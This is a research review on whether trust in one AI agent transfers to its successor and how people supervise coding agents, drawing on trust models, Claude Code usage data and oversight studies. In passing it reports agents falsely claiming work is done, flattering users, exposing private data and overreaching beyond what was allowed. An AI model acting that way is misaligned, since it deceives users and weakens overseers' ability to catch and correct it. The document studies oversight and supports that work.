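These numbers are not really comparable. The parking figure measures changes in individuals' ratings, while the other compares separate groups. The events also differ greatly in seriousness. A car parked once without hitting a cone, whereas a state's algorithm got most of its unemployment benefits wrong. A single wrong refund might reduce trust in B far less than the headlines reduced trust in the second algorithm. A fair comparison would show people one agent succeeding or failing at the same task and ask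 them about the same untried second agent. The second questionnaire that Moradinezhad and Solovey used had this form, but their published comparison of trust concentrates on the final ratings.

The carryover that Biswas and colleagues measured doesn't answer this question either, because their participants used the same assistant throughout. There is good evidence so far that success and failure can each affect trust in another agent, but it doesn't show which has the larger effect.

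### Language models that check their teammates

Nearly all of these results are ratings, which cost the participant nothing. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what an agent pays to check another's work, but the agents doing the checking are language models.

In Chen's game, four players need the answers to four arithmetic puzzles to escape a room. Each player knows only its own puzzle. It can spend a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or offer a password that relies on its teammates' answers. A wrong password kills the player who offers it. If nobody offers one in a round, a player chosen at random dies. Three of the players are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is a scripted partner whose errors Chen controls.

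Some copies remembered earlier games and others did not. The amount of checking by copies without memory is the baseline for a model's caution, and checking less than this when the partner has been reliable counts as trust. The table gives Chen's averages.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a partner that never erred | With a partner that erred in game 1 | Share of checks on partner, no memory | Share after the error in game 1 |
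|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a partner that was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. After the partner's single error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks to that partner. Opus and Sonnet distributed their checks across the team in the same proportions as their copies without memory. Chen concludes that they re-check the whole team, including teammates that never erred, which would be spillover in the strict sense.

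The division is less clear when the early error is compared with a flawless partner instead of with no memory. Sonnet made almost the same number of checks in both cases (2.20 and 2.19), so one early error did not increase its checking, though two errors in the middle of a run raised its average to 2.87. Opus did check more after the early error, and nearly half of its extra checks seem to have gone to the partner that had failed. This estimate multiplies the number of checks by the share aimed at the partner, which was 12% for Opus when the partner was flawless. The same calculation gives about two thirds for GPT-5.1 but only a little over a third for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models that supposedly single out the partner at fault.

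The players also have to infer who made a mistake from conflicting answers or from a teammate's death after a wrong password. A model that checks everyone may therefore be unsure whom to blame, rather than holding one player's error against the others. This uncertainty is less likely at a refund desk, which usually knows which program paid the wrong customer.

The timing of the errors mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner when it erred in games 1 and 2, and 24% when it erred in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

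None of this shows how human supervisors behave. Chen tested no people, used simple puzzles, and ran each model only five times with the flawless partner and ten times with each pattern of errors. The partner also stayed the same throughout a run, so no model had to decide how far to trust a successor. Checking everything turned out badly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose players survived only 44% of the time in the games with errors, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. But almost all of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody offered a password, and a shop that holds a refund overnight for checking faces no comparable harm.

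The study would matter more directly to a shop that used a language model to check B's refunds, since the shop would want to know how quickly that model stops checking. Researchers could also adapt the method to people. They could give B to some staff who had worked with a good A and to others who had never seen A, charge them a small amount per check, and count the checks. The difference between the groups would measure how much A's record affects reliance on B, which ratings can't measure.

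### What a shared name might do

A supplier can sell B as the next version of A or as a new product with a new name, and the choice could change how closely the staff watch B.

The character that moved from the car to the second device is the closest equivalent to a shared name in these experiments, and general trust rose more with it than with separate characters. But participants also saw and heard the same figure in both places and watched it move, so they had good reason to think the same agent was now in charge of the drone. A model name with a higher number suggests at most a related agent. Okuoka and colleagues also cite work by Reig and others, who found that people preferred a service robot to which their own phone assistant had moved. A supplier may therefore want to keep a familiar character for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

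Longoni and colleagues ran one study that involved brands. Its 299 participants read about a scandal over miscalculated unemployment benefits and judged how likely another algorithm, another person or another brand was to make the same mistake. The averages were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. This suggests that people generalize less from a failure they see as one company's than from one they see as an algorithm's. But the study measured spillover between different brands, and the shop's question is about two agents under the same brand. The study by Manoli and colleagues doesn't test this either, because only one agent had the name Ezal.

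So none of these experiments directly tests the effect of a shared brand or model name. In a direct test, everyone would watch the same A and then be given the same B, but half would be told that B is A's next version and half would see it under an unrelated name. The test should also vary whether B is actually a small update of A or a different system, because a shared name is real evidence of similarity if suppliers reserve it for small updates. The results could then show whether people respond to the name or to what the two agents have in common.

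Until someone runs that test, the safest guess is that a shared name raises general trust a little and expectations about a particular task even less. The shared character had about half the effect of telling people that two algorithms came from different contractors. This comparison between experiments is rough, but it suggests that the shop can influence its staff's expectations more by telling them what B has in common with A than by choosing a particular name.

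## A mathematical model of how trust spreads

Soh and colleagues used the ratings from their household robot and simulated car to build mathematical models of how one success or failure changes a person's trust in a machine on other tasks. Earlier models, such as OPTIMo, represented trust as a single number that rose after a success and fell after a failure. If the head of the refund desk had a trust of 0.9 in A, the same 0.9 would apply to refunds, credits and anything else the shop might ask A to do.

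Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function over tasks, with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each task. The head of the desk might trust A at 0.99 for refunds, 0.8 for credits and 0.3 for arguing with a courier company about a lost parcel. When A pays a refund correctly, all three values may rise, but by different amounts. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students' trust in a single agent varied with the task, so a function describes their trust better than one number would.

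### The parts of the model

Their main model is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. It needs each task as a list of numbers, called task features. Soh and colleagues took a short description of each task, such as "Pick and place a glass cup", and looked up its words in GloVe, a published table that gives each English word a list of 50 numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. They averaged these lists to get the task's features, *x*. They didn't give the model labels for the tasks' difficulty or kind.

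Each task also has a hidden score, *f(x)*, which can be any positive or negative number. A high score means the person thinks the robot will probably succeed. Because she is unsure of the scores, the model describes her belief about each one as a bell curve with a mean and a variance.

The *kernel* determines how closely the scores of two tasks move together:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two tasks after the model compresses their 50 features into three. Identical tasks have a kernel value of 1, and very different tasks have a value close to 0. The model learns the compression from participants' ratings, so the kernel measures similarity as people perceive it. One version of the model placed the household jobs that involved picking things up close to one another, and did the same with the jobs that involved moving around the room.

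The *prior mean*, m(x), is the average hidden score before the person has seen the robot do anything. It is low for tasks she expects to be too hard for the robot.

A *probit link* then turns a hidden score into a probability of success, using Φ, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. As the person doesn't know the exact score, her trust is an average over all the scores she considers possible:

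trust in task x = Φ( μ(x) / √(σ² + v(x)) )

In this formula μ(x) is the current mean of the hidden score, v(x) is its variance, and σ² is the noise variance, which allows for luck. Greater uncertainty pulls trust towards 0.5. (The equations Soh and colleagues published also subtract the prior mean inside Φ, which would give hard tasks no lower starting trust than easy ones. The standard form above fits their verbal description.)

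After each outcome, the model uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the hidden scores. A success gives more weight to high scores for the task the person has just watched, and the kernel carries part of that change over to other tasks. The exact result is no longer a bell curve, so before the next outcome the researchers replace it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance.

### One success, worked through

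Suppose the prior mean is 0 for every task, and each hidden score and the noise have variance 1. Trust in the agent then starts at 0.5 for every task. Now the agent succeeds once at one task. How much does trust rise for another task whose similarity to the first is *k*?

An agent succeeds when its hidden score plus some random noise is above zero. This noisy score has a variance of 2, one part from the person's uncertainty and one from luck. Only the hidden scores are linked between tasks, so the correlation between the two noisy scores is k/2. By a standard result for bell curves, the probability that both are above zero is 1/4 + arcsin(k/2)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2, the probability of the first success, gives

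trust after one success = 1/2 + arcsin(k/2)/π

After one success, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.667 for the same task (*k* = 1), to 0.631 for a task with a similarity of 0.8, and to only 0.532 for a task with a similarity of 0.2. The approximation Soh and colleagues use gives nearly the same results (0.668 for *k* = 1). A failure lowers trust by the same amounts, so one failure at a task with a similarity of 0.8 leaves trust at 0.369.

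### Adding a second agent

The published model includes only one robot. Soh and colleagues note that the features could also describe the robot's characteristics, but they leave open whether trust transfers to a new but similar robot. A simple extension would multiply task similarity by agent similarity. This is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose the staff see refunds and credits as 0.8 similar, and A and B as 0.5 similar. One correct refund by A then has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to a credit issued by B, and raises trust in B's credits from 0.5 to 0.564. The same refund would raise trust in A's credits to 0.631.

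A's full record of 1,990 correct refunds and 10 errors makes the model's hidden score for A on refunds almost certain. Trust would then be about 96% for A's credits, 83% for B's refunds and 77% for B's credits. Another 20,000 refunds by A at the same error rate would raise the 77% by less than one percentage point, because the remaining doubt is about B and about credits, and more refunds by A can't resolve either.

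Those percentages look too low for a program that a shop has decided to buy. They are low partly because the starting settings make every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for an untried agent. Few people would believe that about a commercial refund program, and a higher prior mean would raise all three percentages.

Multiplying the similarities also assumes that refunds and credits are equally similar for both agents, although two tasks that are much alike for A may be quite different for B. It allows no transfer when either similarity is zero. Adding the similarities would allow some, so A's success at refunds could raise trust in B at an unrelated job. That might suit people who judge AI as a whole. Because this kernel is never negative, a success by A can't reduce trust in B, so the model can't reproduce the contrast effect that Moradinezhad and Solovey found, in which people trusted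 a good agent less when their other agent was also good.

### Why hard and easy tasks need different starting points

In the experiment, trust after a success carried over more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. A kernel alone can't produce this difference, because it gives refunds and credits the same similarity in both directions. If trust in both starts at the same level, a success at either one raises trust in the other by the same amount.

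Giving the tasks different prior means fixes this. The results below are for a single agent, with a prior mean of 1 for an easy task and −1 for a hard task, a similarity of 0.8, and the other settings as before.

| Outcome the person sees | Task she is then asked about | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the easy task | Hard | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Success at the hard task | Easy | 0.76 | 0.90 |
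| Failure at the easy task | Hard | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Failure at the hard task | Easy | 0.76 | 0.71 |

A person expects the robot to succeed at an easy task, so a success there barely changes her view of it. Success at a hard task surprises her and changes her view a lot. A failure changes her view more when the task is easy, which Soh and colleagues had predicted but couldn't confirm.

However, this repair produces an asymmetry only when we measure the change in trust in points. Both successes in the table raise trust by the same proportion, about 19%, as Bayes' rule requires whatever the prior means are. If people's trust also rose by different proportions in the two directions, no choice of prior mean would reproduce the difference.

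Soh and colleagues tried two ways of including these expectations. One calculated the prior mean from the task features with a linear formula. The other added imaginary successes and failures before the first real observation, to represent a typical participant's earlier experience. The imaginary observations led to better predictions in every comparison.

A larger experiment has since tested whether failures at easy tasks damage trust more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The researchers then gave every participant the same sum of money to bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27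 after one error to $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25, which was not a significant difference.

This is weaker evidence against the prior mean than it seems, because people who watched the tool fail on easy diagrams also watched it succeed on hard ones. In the model, both outcomes are surprising, and the failure lowers trust while the success raises it. With one easy and one hard task and the settings in the table, the two effects would cancel out for a task of medium difficulty. A cleaner test would show each person a single outcome. Anthis and colleagues found that errors on easy diagrams had a significantly worse effect on how useful people expected AI to be, although this was a survey answer and people had nothing at stake in giving it.

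### Do these models predict people's ratings?

A Gaussian process assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Soh and colleagues doubted this and built a second model, a neural network, without that assumption. It stores everything a person has seen the robot do as a list of numbers and updates the list after each outcome, using rules learned from the data. To predict trust in a task, it combines this list with a second list that represents the task.

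The third model is a hybrid that adds a correction from a small neural network to the Bayesian update. The correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian change was close to zero, which suggests that people don't simply follow Bayes' rule. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that participants revised their estimates only about half as far as the rule required. But removing the Bayesian part made the hybrid's predictions worse, possibly because there was too little data to learn the whole update from scratch.

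The researchers tested the models in two ways. They held back about a tenth of the participants at a time and predicted their ratings from everyone else's. They also held back one task at a time and predicted its ratings from those for the other 11. The table gives the average error, with trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
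|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process, imaginary observations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process, linear prior mean | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.174 | 0.202 |
| Gaussian process, same prior mean for all tasks | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single number, updated | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
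| Single number, never updated | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid's errors were 13% to 27% smaller than those of the updated single number. This improvement is real but modest, and in three of the four columns, letting the single number change at all reduced errors by clearly more. The plain Gaussian process only tied with it for new people in the driving simulation. The standard errors are mostly around 0.01, so the ranking of the better models is uncertain.

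Soh and colleagues conclude that accounting for transfer improves predictions. However, they scored the models on ratings from both before and after the demonstrations. A model that represents trust as a single number has to give every task the same starting trust, so it does worse partly because it cannot reflect that people think some tasks are harder. Scoring the models on the change in each rating would have separated this effect from the effect of transfer.

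The word-based features can make very different tasks look similar. After the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted plausible trust levels of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana, but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". Descriptions of refunds and credits would share most of their words too, so features like these could easily miss the judgement that credits require.

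### Skills instead of similarities

Another approach is to describe what a task demands. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives each task a required level, from 0 to 1, of one or more capabilities. The observer doesn't know the agent's own levels but believes that each lies within a range, initially 0 to 1. A success raises the bottom of the range to the level the task required, and a failure lowers the top.

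Suppose that refunds require a level of 0.3 in judgement and credits require 0.6. In the simplest version of the model, intended for robots deciding whether to trust people, trust is the share of the range that lies above the required level. The range starts at 0–1, so trust is 0.7 for refunds and 0.4 for credits. One correct refund narrows the range to 0.3–1, which raises trust in credits to 0.57. If the agent instead starts with one correct credit, the range narrows to 0.6–1 and trust in refunds rises to 1. The model therefore produces the asymmetry between hard and easy tasks without a separate prior mean.

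The simple version is too rigid for a long record. If A gets some refunds right and others wrong, the range shrinks to a single point at 0.3, and trust in credits drops to zero. For longer records, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest fitting the range to the agent's observed success rates. For human observers, they replace the sharp limits with smooth curves.

They tested the human version on 284 people recruited online, who rated how much sensing and processing each of four driving tasks required. The participants then watched videos of a simulated self-driving car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video they rated how much they trusted the car to do the fourth. The average error was 0.196 for the capability model, 0.220 for the Gaussian process and 0.280 for a single-number model similar to OPTIMo.

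The comparison somewhat favours the capability model, because it used each participant's own ratings of what the tasks required, while the Gaussian process used only the words of four descriptions. It doesn't show whether capabilities represent trust better or whether asking people about the tasks provides better data. Under either explanation, a shop could ask its staff what they think credits require before it assigns credits to B. But the capability model, as published, gives every new agent the full range from 0 to 1, so A's record would have no effect when B arrived.

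### Beliefs that are predictable and wrong

All these models predict what people will believe about an agent, not whether it will succeed. If the head of the desk thinks refunds and credits are similar, a prediction that she will trust B with credits can be right even when B gets half of them wrong.

People's sense of similarity may also be systematically wrong for AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how another person or an AI system would do on them. Participants expected the AI's performance to vary less across topics than another person's, which in a Gaussian process would mean higher kernel values for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to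 the choices humans made than to those GPT-4o made.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in all.

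A small language model trained on these responses could predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A Gaussian process would give a similar result if people initially expected success, since failures would then surprise them more.

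However, predictable beliefs were often mistaken. People who saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 did best when the user needed to be 50% confident before relying on an answer, but worst when the user needed to be 99% confident because a mistake did much more harm. The gap at 99% was tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 and at most 0.392 for the others), the beliefs were themselves predictions, and the eight models are long out of date. Still, a more capable successor can evidently be harder to judge from a few good answers than the system it replaces.

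## How familiarity, stakes and attitude to risk change supervision

The staff's beliefs about an agent matter mainly because they can change how closely the staff check its work. The best evidence on checking comes from programmers, who were among the first to give AI agents large amounts of daily work. Many of them have also been through several changes of model, like the one the refund staff will face when B replaces A.

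### Experience with a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can switch on auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

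Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic divides Claude's work into turns, each ending when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On the refund desk, this would mean moving from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent and being able to interrupt it.

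The change of method probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupted each kind of session as often as before, and only the share of auto-approved sessions changed, from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. This is a rough calculation that assumes both kinds of session have the same number of turns, but such a wide gap is hard to believe. Experienced users may also be doing harder work that needs more input, as Anthropic suggests.

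More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. An experienced user who had only become less patient would also interrupt more often.

Other researchers disagree about how much programmers watch agents at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, in July and August 2025. These developers rarely monitored an agent while it ran. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the code afterwards.

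Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners a year later and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission and oversight. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so evidently many people do both. The developers in the earlier study had little to watch because they mostly gave agents small jobs that finished quickly.

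### Did trust pass from one model to the next?

Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked without stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic argues that it would have jumped at each release if capability alone explained the growth. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks while the product improved.

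If users had built trust in each new model from scratch, the longest turns should have shortened at each release and then lengthened again. This didn't happen, which is the best reason in these data to think that trust carried over.

It is a weak reason, because turn length depends on many other things. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its turns may become shorter even if users trust it more. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. Anthropic offers two possible explanations, that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If such changes can reverse the trend, they could also hide a brief loss of trust after a release.

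The auto-approval figures have a selection problem. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day for five months. People who used the agent that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start, while those disappointed by it probably left long before their 750th session. The share of auto-approval could therefore rise without any individual becoming more trusting.

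Settings are another possible explanation. The agent asks for approval by default, so some users may have switched to auto-approval simply because they had learned how. If they left it on when the next model arrived, they would be relying on the new model without having formed any opinion of it. A refund desk could do the same by installing B with the permissions it had given A.

Anthropic's own staff needed to help Claude less over the same period. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes are what one would expect if Claude had improved. An easier mix of tasks could also have contributed to the fall in interventions, because that average is not limited to the hardest tasks. Claude judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

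A better test would compare the same users in the days before and after a release, and separate those who chose auto-approval for the new model from those who left the setting as it was. Without that comparison, the Claude Code data are compatible with users carrying their trust over from one model to the next, but don't establish it.

Practitioners' own accounts make it more plausible that trust in an earlier agent carries over to a new one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. One interviewee had become more trusting as the tools matured, and another mentioned the vendor's reputation. Trust in a vendor would apply to its new agent from the day it went on sale. But the survey question combined tools with vendors, and experience with reputation, so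 it can't show how much of this trust came from an earlier model's work.

### Knowing the agent and knowing the work

Familiarity with an agent tends to reduce checking. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped worrying when the same kinds of request kept coming.

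Users approve some of an agent's requests out of fatigue rather than trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from habit or a deadline.

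Familiarity with the work itself has a different effect, because it helps people recognise mistakes. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted agents more on work they knew less about. One deferred to the agent about software libraries they had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language unfamiliar to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked fine.

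An experiment supports the distinction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the task's automatic checks fail, and one with a *silent defect*, which those checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

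Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects with a usable result (28 of 71). Beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Previous experience with AI agents made no significant difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. A refund clerk who has used A for two years may be no better at spotting B's mistakes than a new colleague who used to handle refunds by hand.

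Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 on a five-point scale when they had missed a silent defect and 4.30 when they had fixed one. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a defect survived, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Participants were rating the final solution after their own checks, which is not quite the same as trusting the agent, but a supervisor who signs off refunds has to make much the same judgement.

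Nearly everybody checked something beyond the automatic tests. The researchers' breakdown of the silent-defect tasks shows that the difficulty was in choosing a check that could expose the defect and then understanding the result.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any additional check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
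| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The number of checks a refund desk makes is therefore a weak measure of its oversight, since staff can reread B's summary of every case without ever comparing the sum with the original order.

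### What changes when more is at stake

People say they check more when an error could do more harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 70.1% oversaw agents more closely when the work was important or risky. While 98.1% were comparatively willing to give an agent read-only access to files, 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer.

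Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues also distinguished between kinds of work. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because other people's decisions depended on knowing exactly how it behaved. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstration, was happy to let the agent run freely.

A supervisor can check an agent more at higher stakes without trusting it less. Suppose the head of the desk believes that B gets one refund in 100 wrong, and that an error loses the whole sum. The expected loss is then 20 cents on an unchecked refund of $20 and $5 on one of $500. If a check costs $1 of staff time, she has reason to check the larger refund and let the smaller one through, even though she trusts B equally with both.

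People's behaviour is less consistent than what they say. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 actions that agents took through its public programming interface, on scales from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. This fits the idea that people supervise risky work more closely. But cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which may reflect how Claude scored the trades more than the trades themselves.

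Few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy. That alone doesn't show that people give agents less autonomy when the stakes rise, because few actions were high-risk at any level of autonomy. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests rather than real work.

Task difficulty, which often comes with high stakes, seems to reduce direct supervision. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

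According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude Code users interrupted Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, but Claude stopped to consult them about twice as often. If A used to ask about unusual refunds and B does not, people will be less involved as soon as B arrives, even though no one decided that unusual refunds need less attention.

Asking people to approve a risky action may also help less than their stated caution suggests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and others wrote rules in advance about which consequences were acceptable. The rules blocked the least overreach, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

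The survey answers and this experiment are compatible if people look harder at actions they recognise as dangerous but don't always recognise the danger. Perceived stakes also depend on the setting. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the programming tasks had felt unimportant and so not worth much effort. Experiments in which participants have nothing to lose may therefore understate how well people check when real money is involved.

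### Risk tolerance

People respond differently to similar requests from an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% wanted the agent to ask permission every time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. Almost a quarter (23.4%) would never let an agent delete files, and a much larger group was reluctant to but didn't rule it out.

These differences may reflect people's circumstances as well as their tolerance for risk. One interviewee relied on backups to undo mistakes, and others worked in a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can do little damage. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment like this. Someone who lets an agent delete files that she can restore in a minute may be less tolerant of harm than someone who forbids deletion and has no backups. The survey did not measure risk tolerance separately, so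 it cannot distinguish its effect from that of circumstances.

The drone game run by Xie and colleagues gives clearer evidence. The participants' own preferences were known, and risk-takers and cautious people reacted in opposite ways to a drone they thought was risk-seeking. So risk tolerance doesn't simply make a person more or less willing to delegate to every agent. If B is quicker than A to pay doubtful claims, a cautious manager may supervise B more closely, while a bolder one may relax supervision.

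A deadline can also lead people with a low tolerance for risk to check less. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read none of the code and only tested it afterwards. It is hard to say whether this reflects the practitioner's own attitude to risk or the employer's, since the person who skips a check may not bear the consequences of an error.

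Tolerating a risk is different from failing to notice it. Dissanayake and colleagues heard examples of both in preliminary interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One user knew they weren't evaluating the agent's work, and called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said that when really busy they might not realise this was happening. Both kinds of user would leave the same gap in the refund desk's log of checks, but only the second would be surprised to learn how many errors had got through.

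### After a failure

A bad experience can make people reluctant to delegate, but this depends on what went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as ignoring an instruction, falsely reporting that work is done, and running on without making progress. The researchers then gave 73 experienced users short scenarios covering five kinds of failure per person. Participants rated how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate in future.

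The kind of failure significantly affected all three ratings, including willingness to delegate (p = 0.004). The effect was much clearer for seriousness (test statistic 115) than for willingness (43). People apparently agree more about which failures are serious than about which should make them stop delegating. Participants gave these ratings only after reading about a failure, so the results show that some failures lower willingness more than others, but not how much any failure lowers it.

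Participants also considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. Of the 16 who rated excessive flattery, 13 had encountered it in an agent, but only one of the 14 who rated the exposure of private information had encountered that. This may be because exposure is rarer, or because users seldom see it happen. If users don't notice the worst failures, those failures can't make them less willing to delegate.

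People's memories were not much help either. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of this kind, and the number who mentioned each type of failure was unrelated to the number who later recognised it (correlation −0.06). A shop that relies on its staff's memories of A will get a poor summary of what A did wrong.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully again, and that a single success may be enough to end this.

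This result is fragile because the second group had only six people. The counts also don't quite match the 40% catch rate that Dissanayake and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for silent defects that came after a visible failure. That rate would be 14 out of 35, but these two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and the difference is no longer significant in a simple exact test (p of about 0.14).

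There is more data on the improvement between rounds. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed, and the share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of this. But participants did additional checks equally often in both rounds, and the checks got better. One participant who had expected to pass all three tasks learned that one had failed and suspected traps from then on. Learning that they had missed an error may have taught people more than watching the agent fail openly.

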